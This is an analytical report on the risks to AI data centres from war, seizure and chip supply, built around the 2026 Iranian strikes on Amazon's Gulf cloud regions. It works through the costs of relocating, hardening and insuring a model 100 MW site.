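# Relocating or defending AI data centres: the choices open to companies and what they cost

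## What an AI data centre is, what it costs and who controls it

An AI data centre is one or more buildings that house the specialised computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence. Until recently, companies chose sites mainly by where they could get electricity, how soon and at what price. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (Zabelin, 2026) describes this as one of the first times anyone had treated large-scale computing as a military target.

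Owners now also have to consider the risk of war. They can relocate by moving customers' work, moving machines or building planned capacity in another country. They can harden a site by adding concrete, putting it underground or installing spare systems. They can arrange air defence to detect drones and missiles and jam them or shoot them down. Or they can place the computing under a government's legal control or protection, at home or in an allied state. The value of each option depends on what is on the site, what it cost and who would bear the loss.

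### Inside the building

The most expensive things in an AI data centre are its accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers mount them in servers, stack the servers in racks and connect the racks with a very fast network. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 GPUs, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI. That rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Power comes from the grid through a substation, from generators on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup. The plans for one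 site that serves the AI company Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators.

Much of this equipment stands in the open. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts find new sites by looking for rows of cooling units and backup generators on satellite images, so an owner cannot expect to keep a large site secret. The outdoor equipment is also a weak point. Zabelin notes that damage to transformers, cooling or fibre links can disable a facility even if its servers are untouched, and that replacements can take months. The consultancy McKinsey reports that lead times for generators, chillers, transformers and switchgear have more than doubled since 2019, in some cases to more than three years.

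The industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) because electricity limits how many chips a site can run, and the power connection stays when owners replace the chips every few years. A megawatt figure can refer to IT power, which the servers and network draw, or to facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Published costs per megawatt therefore differ by about a third depending on which measure is used. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's current count.

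### Training, inference and distance

Training builds a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it. The accelerators in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so they need to be close together. Companies can split a run between sites, but the links add points of failure. Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years from late 2025.

Inference means using a finished model to answer requests. Each request needs only a small group of machines, so a company can spread inference over many places. In its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, the property services firm JLL expects inference to overtake training as the larger AI workload in 2027 and to bring new sites closer to users, since distance adds delay. McKinsey also places inference close to major users.

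Epoch AI disagrees about the delay. It calculates that a signal in fibre, which covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, needs 12.5 milliseconds for the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York and about 50 for the 10,000 kilometres to Tokyo. A model that writes 100 words a second needs ten seconds for a 1,000-word answer, so distance hardly matters for text, though it does matter for vehicles, some video games and other uses that need a reply almost at once. The rest of inference is more likely to be tied to a region by the customer's own data, which often sits in a nearby cloud data centre, and by laws that require some data to stay in the country.

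Cloud companies organise those data centres into regions and availability zones. A region is a geographical area where customers choose to keep data and run software. It usually contains several zones, each made up of one or more data centres with separate power, cooling and network links. Amazon keeps a region's zones many kilometres apart but within about 100 kilometres of one another, near enough to copy data between them almost instantly. A service that runs in two or three zones should keep working if one is lost.

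This design relies on zones not failing together. If each zone is down 0.1% of the time and failures are independent, two given zones are down together one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), and three zones one billionth. But if a common cause also disables all three for one day in ten years, they are down together about 1/3,650 of the time, and a fourth zone in the same region would barely improve that. Fires and burst pipes are nearly independent across zones, but deliberate attacks are not, because an attacker who can reach one zone can usually reach the others. Zones also do little to protect a large training cluster, which is all in one place. Its owner can restart training from a saved copy only where a comparable cluster is free.

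### What it costs

Shell cost here means land, power supply and building, without chips and servers. All-in cost adds chips, servers and networking.

JLL estimates that data centre construction cost a global average of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, up from $7.7 million in 2020, and forecasts $11.3 million for 2026. JLL's *2026 average data center construction costs in the largest global markets* compares cities using the cost of an air-cooled building, excluding land, and adds 10% for liquid cooling. A liquid-cooled AI site built at the 2026 average would therefore cost about $12.4 million per megawatt before land.

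All-in estimates vary much more. Epoch AI gives $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware, and closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Zabelin gives a cost of more than $30 billion and an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts for Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. Spread over all 5 gigawatts, that would be $6 million per megawatt, well below the price of an empty building. The cost makes sense only for the first gigawatt, at about $30 million per megawatt, which is in line with Epoch AI's figure for facility power.

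Other estimates are higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives the brokerage Bernstein's estimate as $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia's as $50–60 billion. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a gigawatt with Nvidia's next generation of chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Thirty million dollars per megawatt ($30 billion per gigawatt) is therefore a fair price for a site with 2025 chips but a low one for a site ordered today.

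This report compares the costs of insurance, delay, concrete and air defence using one example, a 100 MW AI data centre that costs $3 billion in total, including $1.2 billion for the shell. The 100 MW refers to facility power; 100 MW of server power would cost $4.4 billion at Epoch AI's price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, also models a 100 MW site, which it calls "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". It puts the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 chips on a little over 200 MW of computing capacity. At that ratio of chips to computing capacity, the example site holds about 38,000 chips.

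| The example facility | |
|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW |
| IT power | about 77 MW |
| Accelerators | about 38,000, in some 530 racks |
| Shell cost | $1.2 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | $1.8 billion |
| All-in cost | $3 billion |
| Capital cost per year | about $590 million |
| Electricity per year | about $50 million |
| Revenue at full capacity, with new chips | up to about $200 million a month |

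Estimates of the split between building and equipment differ. Bernstein's figures for a single rack, $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure, give nearly the same proportions as the example. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80% of capital spending, and Epoch AI's figure is around 70%. At those shares, the building for a $3 billion site would cost only $600–900 million, and more of the site's value would be in the racks.

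The yearly capital cost is the purchase price multiplied by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price that an owner must earn back each year to recover the money with interest over the asset's working life. For an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor equals *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks, which age fast, and 0.13 for buildings. In the example, the capital cost is 0.24 × $1.8 billion + 0.13 × $1.2 billion, or $588 million a year. Electricity adds about $52 million a year at Epoch AI's average US industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71% utilisation. An idle site avoids the electricity bill but still has the full capital cost, so companies care a lot about time to power, the time from the decision to build until the site has electricity and can run.

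The revenue figure is the least certain in the table. Phillips-Robins and colleagues derive it from a rental price of about $10 per chip-hour and 70% utilisation, and they expect the price to fall as newer chips arrive.

### Who owns it, who runs it and who can lose

The $3 billion rarely belongs to one party. In colocation, a landlord owns the building, power and cooling equipment, and tenants bring their own chips. If a missile destroyed the example facility under such a lease, the landlord would lose $1.2 billion of property and the tenant $1.8 billion. Their lost income would differ even more. Large tenants pay roughly $150 to $200 per kilowatt per month, according to McKinsey, so the landlord would lose at most $20 million a month in rent, while the tenant might lose nearly $200 million a month in computing sales.

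Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres in many countries, often own both the building and the chips, but another company may use them. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner at Abilene, where OpenAI uses the machines, and Amazon as the owner at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of leading AI models do not own the chips they use.

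Stargate UAE shows how widely these roles can be divided among companies and countries. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is building the campus and will operate it with several US companies, according to an official announcement in Epoch AI's records. Zabelin names OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In the plan for the first gigawatt, G42 is the owner, Oracle is an operator, and OpenAI is the customer that needs the machines for its models. The UAE is the host state, the country where the site is located. The United States is the home state of Oracle and OpenAI, the country where they are headquartered.

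An attack would hurt each of the five parties differently. G42 would lose buildings. Oracle would have staff in danger and contracts it could not fulfil. OpenAI would lose computing time, which it could replace only if someone had spare capacity to sell. The UAE would lose services that its own banks and ministries may depend on, and some of its reputation as a safe place to invest. The US government would have to decide whether to defend American companies' operations abroad, and would worry about where advanced chips ended up. A bank that had lent money for construction would still be owed repayment, but its collateral would be a damaged building and chips that lose most of their value within a few years.

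Neither the host state nor the company's home state fully controls a foreign company's data centre. The host can cut the power, change the law or send in the police, while the home state can give orders to the company and, for American chips, refuse permission to export them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction between activity linked to a country through a company's headquarters and activity on its soil, and they find that neither link alone establishes government control. A country's totals for the two can differ widely. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnam's companies hold one and its territory hosts four.

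### Where the computing is

Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new computing in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), who reported on the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips, but they are weaker on average. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

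Counting buildings is a misleading way to compare countries' AI data centres. Brookings' *The future of data centers* (2025) ranks Germany second, ahead of China, because its list includes ordinary data centres of every size. Electrical capacity is a better measure, although it still includes non-AI computing. In 2025 the United States had 36 of the world's 83 gigawatts (43%) and China had 20 (24%), according to McKinsey.

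All countries other than the United States and China, including the Gulf states, together hold the remaining 18% or so of AI computing. The Gulf therefore stands to lose mostly capacity that companies have planned but not yet built. In 2025, the US government described the Abu Dhabi campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States.

Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI. They also found that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

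## What makes a location unsafe, and the attacks of 2026

The owner of a data centre faces at least five dangers, and a defence against one often does nothing to stop another. People who call one country safer than another for a data centre usually have only one of these dangers in mind.

A physical attack destroys or disables the site, or the power lines, cooling equipment or cables it depends on. The attacker may use a missile, a drone or bolt cutters.

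Theft and spying do not destroy the building. A hacker, an intruder or an employee copies customers' data or a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough chips run the model. A thief may also take the chips. Most physical security at data centres is meant to prevent theft and spying. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists high fences, controlled access and cameras, which work against a person on the ground but are useless against a drone.

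Without breaking in, the host government can take over a data centre, make the operator hand over data or order it to cut off a customer. Such an order may be legal in that country.

Losing the chip supply does damage more slowly. The machines keep running, but the owner cannot replace them, because the home state refuses an export licence or the factories stop delivering. Within a few years, the owner of the example facility would still have a $1.2 billion shell and a good power connection, but the chips would be obsolete.

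The last risk is local politics. A council may refuse a permit, a regulator may withhold a grid connection, or voters may pass a ban. This mostly affects unbuilt sites, so the owner loses land, fees and time.

A data centre deep inside an authoritarian state may be out of range of every enemy drone but entirely at the mercy of the host government. The Gulf states had nearly the opposite problem. Their governments wanted data centres and attracted them with cheap land and energy, so local politics was unlikely to stop a project, but Iran later bombed three of Amazon's data centres there.

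### The strikes of 1 March

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at its neighbours. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE on 1 March with Shahed 136 drones, which crash into their targets and explode. A drone that hit nearby damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain.

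Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). Some later accounts, however, place the attack before sunrise. AWS first told customers that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused sparks and fire. It attributed the damage to drones about 36 hours after the impact, in a notice that w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) reproduces.

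Fire and water added to the damage from the explosions. Debris started fires, and local fire departments cut both the mains power and the generators while they put the fires out, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The water then damaged equipment that the drones had not hit. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, citing Business Insider, describes what happened at the two UAE buildings. At one, staff evacuated, the water rose to more than an inch, and the site lost over a dozen racks of servers that customers rent, along with some other racks. The second shut down after what Business Insider called an indirect impact and a small fire, though Amazon's public statement describes both buildings as "directly struck".

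Damage that is modest to repair can be very expensive if it keeps the rest of the site from running. At the example facility, a dozen racks would be worth about $41 million, or 1.4% of the all-in cost. Closing the whole site would lose up to $200 million in revenue a month. Over six months, the loss could reach $1.2 billion, as much as the shell cost.

Two of the three availability zones in the UAE region went down, as did one in the Bahrain region. About 60 AWS services failed or faltered, including rented servers, file storage and databases. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* names some of the affected customers: the ride and delivery company Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and three large banks, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank.

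Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes it as regional and global, while Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, calls it localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures. Nearly all the named victims were Gulf businesses, which fits Chan's description better.

AWS waived the UAE region's usage charges for March. *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026) puts the cost at an estimated $150 million, which excludes damage to buildings and machines. The waiver equalled about 1% of AWS's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when it took in $42.2 billion, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. It was also less than the example facility could earn in a month at full capacity.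 The strikes hit general-purpose cloud regions, and a comparable strike on one large AI site could cost more in lost sales.

### From March to September

Iran kept attacking. On 23 March, AWS said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that another strike set fire to a facility there on 1 April, and that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that civil defence crews had responded.

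Kantrowitz (2026), in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai*, quotes an internal Amazon memo from about that time that described zones in both regions as "hard down" and others as impaired but functioning. Amazon told its own teams to shrink their services to the minimum so that customers could use the remaining capacity while they moved out. Later in April, the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. At the end of the month, AWS said repairs in both countries would take several more months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still disrupted in the UAE.

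The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) attacked Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles. Iranian state media called it retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). Satellite images showed damage at two sites in the towns of Zallaq and Askar, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The strike seems to have had no further effect on Amazon's services, because the customers had already left.

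On 15 September, AWS announced in two notices that some customer data was permanently lost (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Customers lost anything they had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most had restored their systems elsewhere from backups or from copies of data they could still reach. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and on the equipment all three share. It said it was replacing infrastructure in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months". It promised only another update in early 2027 for Bahrain. As of early December, nine months after the first strike, those notices appear to be the company's latest account of the damage, so neither region has a public date for full service.

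### Why the zones did not help enough

Availability zones protect a service only if they fail independently, and Iran hit two of them in the UAE at almost the same time. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS acknowledged that damage across several zones in Bahrain had exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand. Customers there who followed the standard advice and kept a copy of their data in every zone could still have lost all of it.

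Capacity was a second problem. Suppose a service needs 100 MW and runs in three equal zones. If it has to survive the loss of one zone, each zone must be able to carry half the load, so the owner builds 3 × 50 = 150 MW. If it has to survive the loss of two, each must be able to carry the full load, so the owner builds 3 × 100 = 300 MW. At the example facility's $30 million per megawatt, the cost rises from $4.5 billion to $9 billion. Few customers would pay for that much idle equipment to cover an event that had never happened. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, made the same point about a single zone, telling Chan that it can lose one of its data centres but may not have enough machines left for the work if it loses several.

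The usual reliability figures also assume quick repairs. A zone that is down 0.1% of the time loses about nine hours a year. A zone with one six-month outage in ten years is down 5% of the time, fifty times as much. Even if two such zones failed independently, both would be down at once 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), compared with 0.0001% for two ordinary zones. Repairs usually take a long time in a war because spare parts arrive slowly, staff have to evacuate and the attacker may return. Bahrain's engineers had three weeks between the first strike and the next disruption.

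A copy in another country does not share these weaknesses unless the war reaches that country too. Amazon urged its Gulf customers to move to other regions within days, and those with backups abroad mostly recovered.

### Iran's lists of targets

Soon after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the IRGC considered "legitimate targets". The list covered offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counts 29 sites in the region and adds the software company Palantir. Bisnow's *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech* quotes the caption on one version: "Enemy's technological infrastructure: Iran's new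 goals in the region."

On 31 March, the IRGC issued a broader threat, which named 18 companies according to Circlo, a minor news site. Republic Bharat's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* lists several that have no large cloud business, including Tesla, Boeing and HP. The strike that set fire to the Bahrain facility came on 1 April.

In April, the IRGC named Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi campus, in a video. Tom's Hardware also lists the $30 billion site among those the IRGC has directly threatened, but places it in Dubai. Unlike Amazon's buildings, much of the campus has not been built yet, so a threat can do damage without an attack if it persuades lenders, customers or engineers to stay away.

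The lists are a poor guide to which building Iran will hit next. Every Iranian strike that CNN and Tom's Hardware link to a particular company hit Amazon's infrastructure, while the other firms were only threatened. The lists are better evidence of how Iran chooses targets, since nearly all the companies named are American, whether or not they do military work in the Gulf. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that to Iran an Amazon building "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

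The danger to a site therefore depends on its owner's home state and its tenants as well as its location. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, runs the damaged building in Askar, and AWS has equipment there, according to ICT Business. Batelco's property was damaged because of a foreign customer. Chinese firms such as Alibaba also operate in the region, but Iran has much less reason to attack them.

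RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, since the drones can easily strike something so large and most of Iran's other attacks had been fairly precise. It suggests three possible motives: to scare investors away from America's Gulf partners, to learn whether the sites mattered to enemy forces, and to make ordinary people feel the war by stopping their payments and deliveries. The IRGC itself cited Amazon's work for the US military, which is the only motive that depends on what the computers were doing. Scaring investors and disrupting daily life would be reasons to attack almost any prominent American data centre within range, so an owner who turned away military customers would remove only one reason for an attack.

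### Ukraine and Russia

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the March strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware. Microsoft reported in 2022 that one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre, so CNN is wrong to describe physical attacks on data centres as unique to 2026. Ukraine kept its public services running, and even expanded them, partly by using cloud computing outside the country. RUSI cites this as evidence that a state can be more resilient with its data spread abroad than with all of it at home.

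Cheap drones have made distance from a border less protection than it was when only a few large powers had long-range missiles. Ukraine has repeatedly hit facilities more than a thousand miles inside Russia with long-range drones, Bisnow notes, and has smuggled short-range drones into the country to attack places it could not otherwise reach. Bisnow does not list any data centres among the targets, but the same methods would work against one.

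### Is anywhere safer?

In the Gulf, physical attack is plainly the greatest danger. Amazon has already lost one whole cloud region and part of another to it, and insurers have become wary. The Gulf is also vulnerable because it depends on American chips, which Washington can withhold. According to CNN, its governments have agreed to give up Chinese technology in return for closer ties with the United States, which leaves them fewer alternatives and makes them a more attractive target for Iran. Political support for building data centres there is still strong.

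Companies and governments have responded to the war without abandoning the region. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is rethinking how and where to build the 5-gigawatt campus. AWS said in late August that its first Saudi region was still on track to open in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Amazon evidently does not consider all Gulf locations equally risky. Saudi Arabia is much larger than Bahrain, and a site there can be farther from Iran, though still within missile range.

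Northern Europe is far from Iran but close to Russia. Helsinki, Stockholm, Oslo and Copenhagen all lie within a thousand miles of Russian territory, and Ukraine has been hitting targets inside Russia at that distance. NATO is their main protection. A Russian missile strike on a Finnish data centre would risk war with the United States and most of Europe, whereas the UAE and Bahrain hosted American bases but had no comparable treaty guarantee. This kind of deterrence works better against open attack than against sabotage that a government can deny, such as a cut cable or a fire at a substation. Northern Europe looks well protected against seizure by the host government, because an owner can challenge the government in independent courts. But it makes none of the leading AI chips, so it depends on Taiwan like everyone else.

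In peacetime, a data centre in Taiwan would have the advantage of being close to the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. But China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the strait between them is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could shut down a data centre without anyone attacking the building. Moving the site to Texas would avoid the risk of attack or blockade there, but a war over Taiwan would still cut off its replacement chips, as it would for sites in Finland and Abu Dhabi. Elsewhere in the Pacific, Japan hosts large American bases, as the Gulf states do, and is within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles, while southern Australia is thousands of kilometres farther away.

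The United States is the hardest of the four for a foreign army to reach. American companies there also avoid dealing with a foreign host government, though their own government can still compel them. Even so, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Bisnow that someone could launch drones from inside the country or from a neighbouring one, much as Ukraine did with the drones it smuggled into Russia. No one has yet done this to an American data centre, and police and intelligence services have a chance to stop a plot before launch. The risk for any one site in a given year is probably small.

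The consequences could be larger in the United States than in the Gulf, because much more depends on American sites. In October 2025, a software fault at a single AWS data centre in Northern Virginia took more than 6.5 million websites offline and caused over $1 billion in losses worldwide, according to Bisnow. Engineers fixed it within hours. The drone attacks in the UAE and Bahrain disrupted far fewer people, despite doing far more physical damage. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, experts said the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in wartime. Spying is also a serious threat in the United States, since hackers working for China, Russia and Iran can reach American servers from their own countries.

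Local opposition is much more likely than a drone attack to obstruct a company that wants to build in the United States soon. Residents in many parts of the country opposed new data centres before the war, and Bisnow found that some now cite the Gulf strikes as another reason. Elena Schlossberg, who leads a campaign group in Prince William County, Virginia, said an attack there was "not an if but a when".

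## Expected loss and insurance against war

An owner choosing between staying, protecting a site and building elsewhere needs an estimate of what attacks would cost in an average year. The usual measure is the yearly expected loss:

*E* = *p* × (*s* × *V* + *m* × *R*)

Here *p* is the probability that an attack damages the site in a given year, *V* is the site's value, and *s* is the share of that value the attack destroys. After the attack, the site stays closed for *m* months and loses income *R* each month.

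A fairly light strike like those in the UAE, followed by a six-month closure, would cost the example facility up to $1.24 billion in equipment and income. The expected loss is up to $12.4 million a year if the yearly probability of such a strike is 1%, and up to $124 million if it is 10%. If a missile destroyed the whole site and rebuilding took two years, the owner would lose $3 billion of property and up to $4.8 billion of income. At a 1% yearly probability, that is an expected loss of up to $78 million a year. Lost income makes up 97% of the loss from the light strike, so a policy that paid only for damaged equipment would cover little of it.

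The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the chance that war reaches the country that year multiplied by the chance that the site is hit if it does. Suppose a war occurs once in twenty years and one prominent site in ten is hit. The probability is then 0.5% in an ordinary year, but it rises to 10% once a war begins, when the owner can no longer move the building.

### Buying cover or reducing the risk

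Economists usually divide responses to a risk into three kinds, following Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Market insurance is an ordinary policy, which moves part of the cost to someone else but leaves the danger unchanged. Self-insurance means spending money to make a loss smaller, and self-protection means spending money to make it less likely. Insurers use "self-insurance" differently, to mean that a company bears its own losses.

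A data-centre owner can do all three. Political violence cover is market insurance. Spare transformers, walls between computer halls and a copy of the data abroad reduce *s* or *m*. Air defence reduces *p*, as does building planned capacity in a safer country. Some measures reduce *p* as well as *s* or *m*. A concrete roof, for example, might stop a small drone outright and limit the damage from a larger one.

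These choices affect one another. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) applies the distinction to health insurance and treats reducing the size of a loss as a substitute for a policy, since people with less to lose need less cover. Reducing the probability of a loss can make a policy more attractive if the insurer charges safer customers less, or less attractive if everyone pays the same rate, because well-protected customers then pay more than their risk warrants. In the Gulf, whether an owner can buy cover at all may depend on how well the site is protected. The reinsurance broker Howden Re reports in *Navigating a market in motion*, its account of the July 2026 renewals, that experienced insurers there still sell selectively, particularly to well-protected sites with clear data.

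Loss reduction and insurance are usually substitutes, but Bourgeon and Picard show that they can be complements when protective spending does little to limit the largest losses and insurance is expensive relative to expected claims. Both conditions could easily hold for a data centre in a war. Concrete that limits the damage from a drone may do nothing against a cruise missile, so the owner would still want insurance for the worst case.

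For an owner with debts, reducing the size of a loss is also worth more than reducing its probability by the same proportion. If the light strike has a 10% probability, halving either the probability or the damage cuts the expected loss from $124 million to $62 million a year. But in the year of the attack, an owner who halved the probability loses $1.24 billion, while one who halved the damage loses $620 million. Ehrlich and Yin conclude more generally that, for someone who dislikes risk, the last dollar spent on prevention has to cut the expected loss by more than the last dollar spent on limiting damage.

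### The war exclusion

Ordinary property insurance seldom covers war damage because most commercial policies exclude "hostile or warlike action" by a government or sovereign power, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). In the UAE, insurers typically sell war cover as an add-on and pass most of the risk to international reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers (Middle East Insurance Review, *UAE insurers navigate geopolitical tensions following strong 2025 financial year*, 2026). Policies that cover campuses under construction and delays in opening them usually exclude war too.

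Bracewell nevertheless thinks some owners have a credible argument against the exclusion. When Iran damages a building in a Gulf state that is not a party to the war, the owner can argue that the attack was a spillover, an act of regional aggression rather than a warlike action against the insured. This argument looks weak for Amazon's buildings. The standard exclusion depends on what the attacker did and whether the attacker was a government, and it does not require the host state to be at war. The IRGC is part of Iran's armed forces, and it publicly named Amazon as a target.

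The leading American case, *Merck v. ACE* (2023), does not help owners much either. A New Jersey appeals court ruled that insurers had to cover losses from malware that Russia's military had allegedly released against Ukraine and that spread through commercial accounting software. Covington, the law firm that won the case for Merck, stresses that the outcome depends on the exclusion's wording and the facts of each loss. But the court distinguished the malware from actual hostilities involving armed force, and a Shahed drone strike is plainly armed force. The ruling is more useful to an owner whose data centre is shut down by a state-backed hacker, and perhaps to one whose data centre is sabotaged in a way that nobody can trace to a government.

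Political violence cover fills much of the gap by paying for physical damage from war, terrorism or unrest, and it may also pay for income lost during repairs. But some war policies exclude conflicts between states, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). Such a policy might pay for damage from a bomb planted by a militant group but not from an Iranian missile.

An undamaged site can also lose income if an attack hits the power station or water supply it relies on. Iran struck power and desalination plants in Kuwait directly in July, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *War, uncertainty and other matters* (2026). McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* explains that cover for such a shutdown may depend on how the policy defines "dependent property", the outside suppliers and facilities that the business relies on.

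Political violence insurance may not cover seizure. When the Taliban took over a warehouse in Afghanistan in 2021, the owner claimed under a political violence policy, and the claim reached reinsurers. Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability* (2026) reports the court's ruling that cover for physical damage did not extend to loss by seizure, which the policy excluded, whether or not the people seizing the property were a lawful government. A data-centre owner who is more worried about seizure by the host state than attack by its enemies therefore needs political risk insurance, which is broader and can cover confiscation and forced abandonment.

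### What war cover costs

Before the war, a $100 million policy against war and terrorism in the Middle East cost about $250,000 a year, according to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, cited in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). By 2 April 2026, the same policy cost $5 million, and the most cover a developer could buy for a single data centre had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

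| The example facility, worth $3 billion | Before the war | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $100 million of cover for a year | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Most cover available for one property | $3 billion | $100 million |
| Premium for full cover | $7.5 million | $150 million, if anyone sold it |
| Premium for the cover available | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Value left uninsured | none | $2.9 billion |

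In April, the owner would have paid two-thirds of the old premium for one-thirtieth of the old cover. Nearly 97% of the property, and perhaps all of the lost income, would have been uninsured.

The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings put the cost of war insurance for Gulf real estate somewhat higher, at 6% to 8% of property value, up from well below 1% in peacetime. Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026) repeats the figure from The Wall Street Journal. At those rates, insuring the whole example facility would cost $180–240 million a year.

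Whether an owner could afford $150 million for insurance depends on which part of the business it owns. A company that owns the whole data centre and sells computing at full capacity might take in $2.4 billion a year, so the insurance would take about 6% of its revenue. A landlord who owns only the $1.2 billion shell earns at most $240 million a year in rent. Insuring the shell at S&P's rates would cost $72–96 million, or 30% to 40% of that rent.

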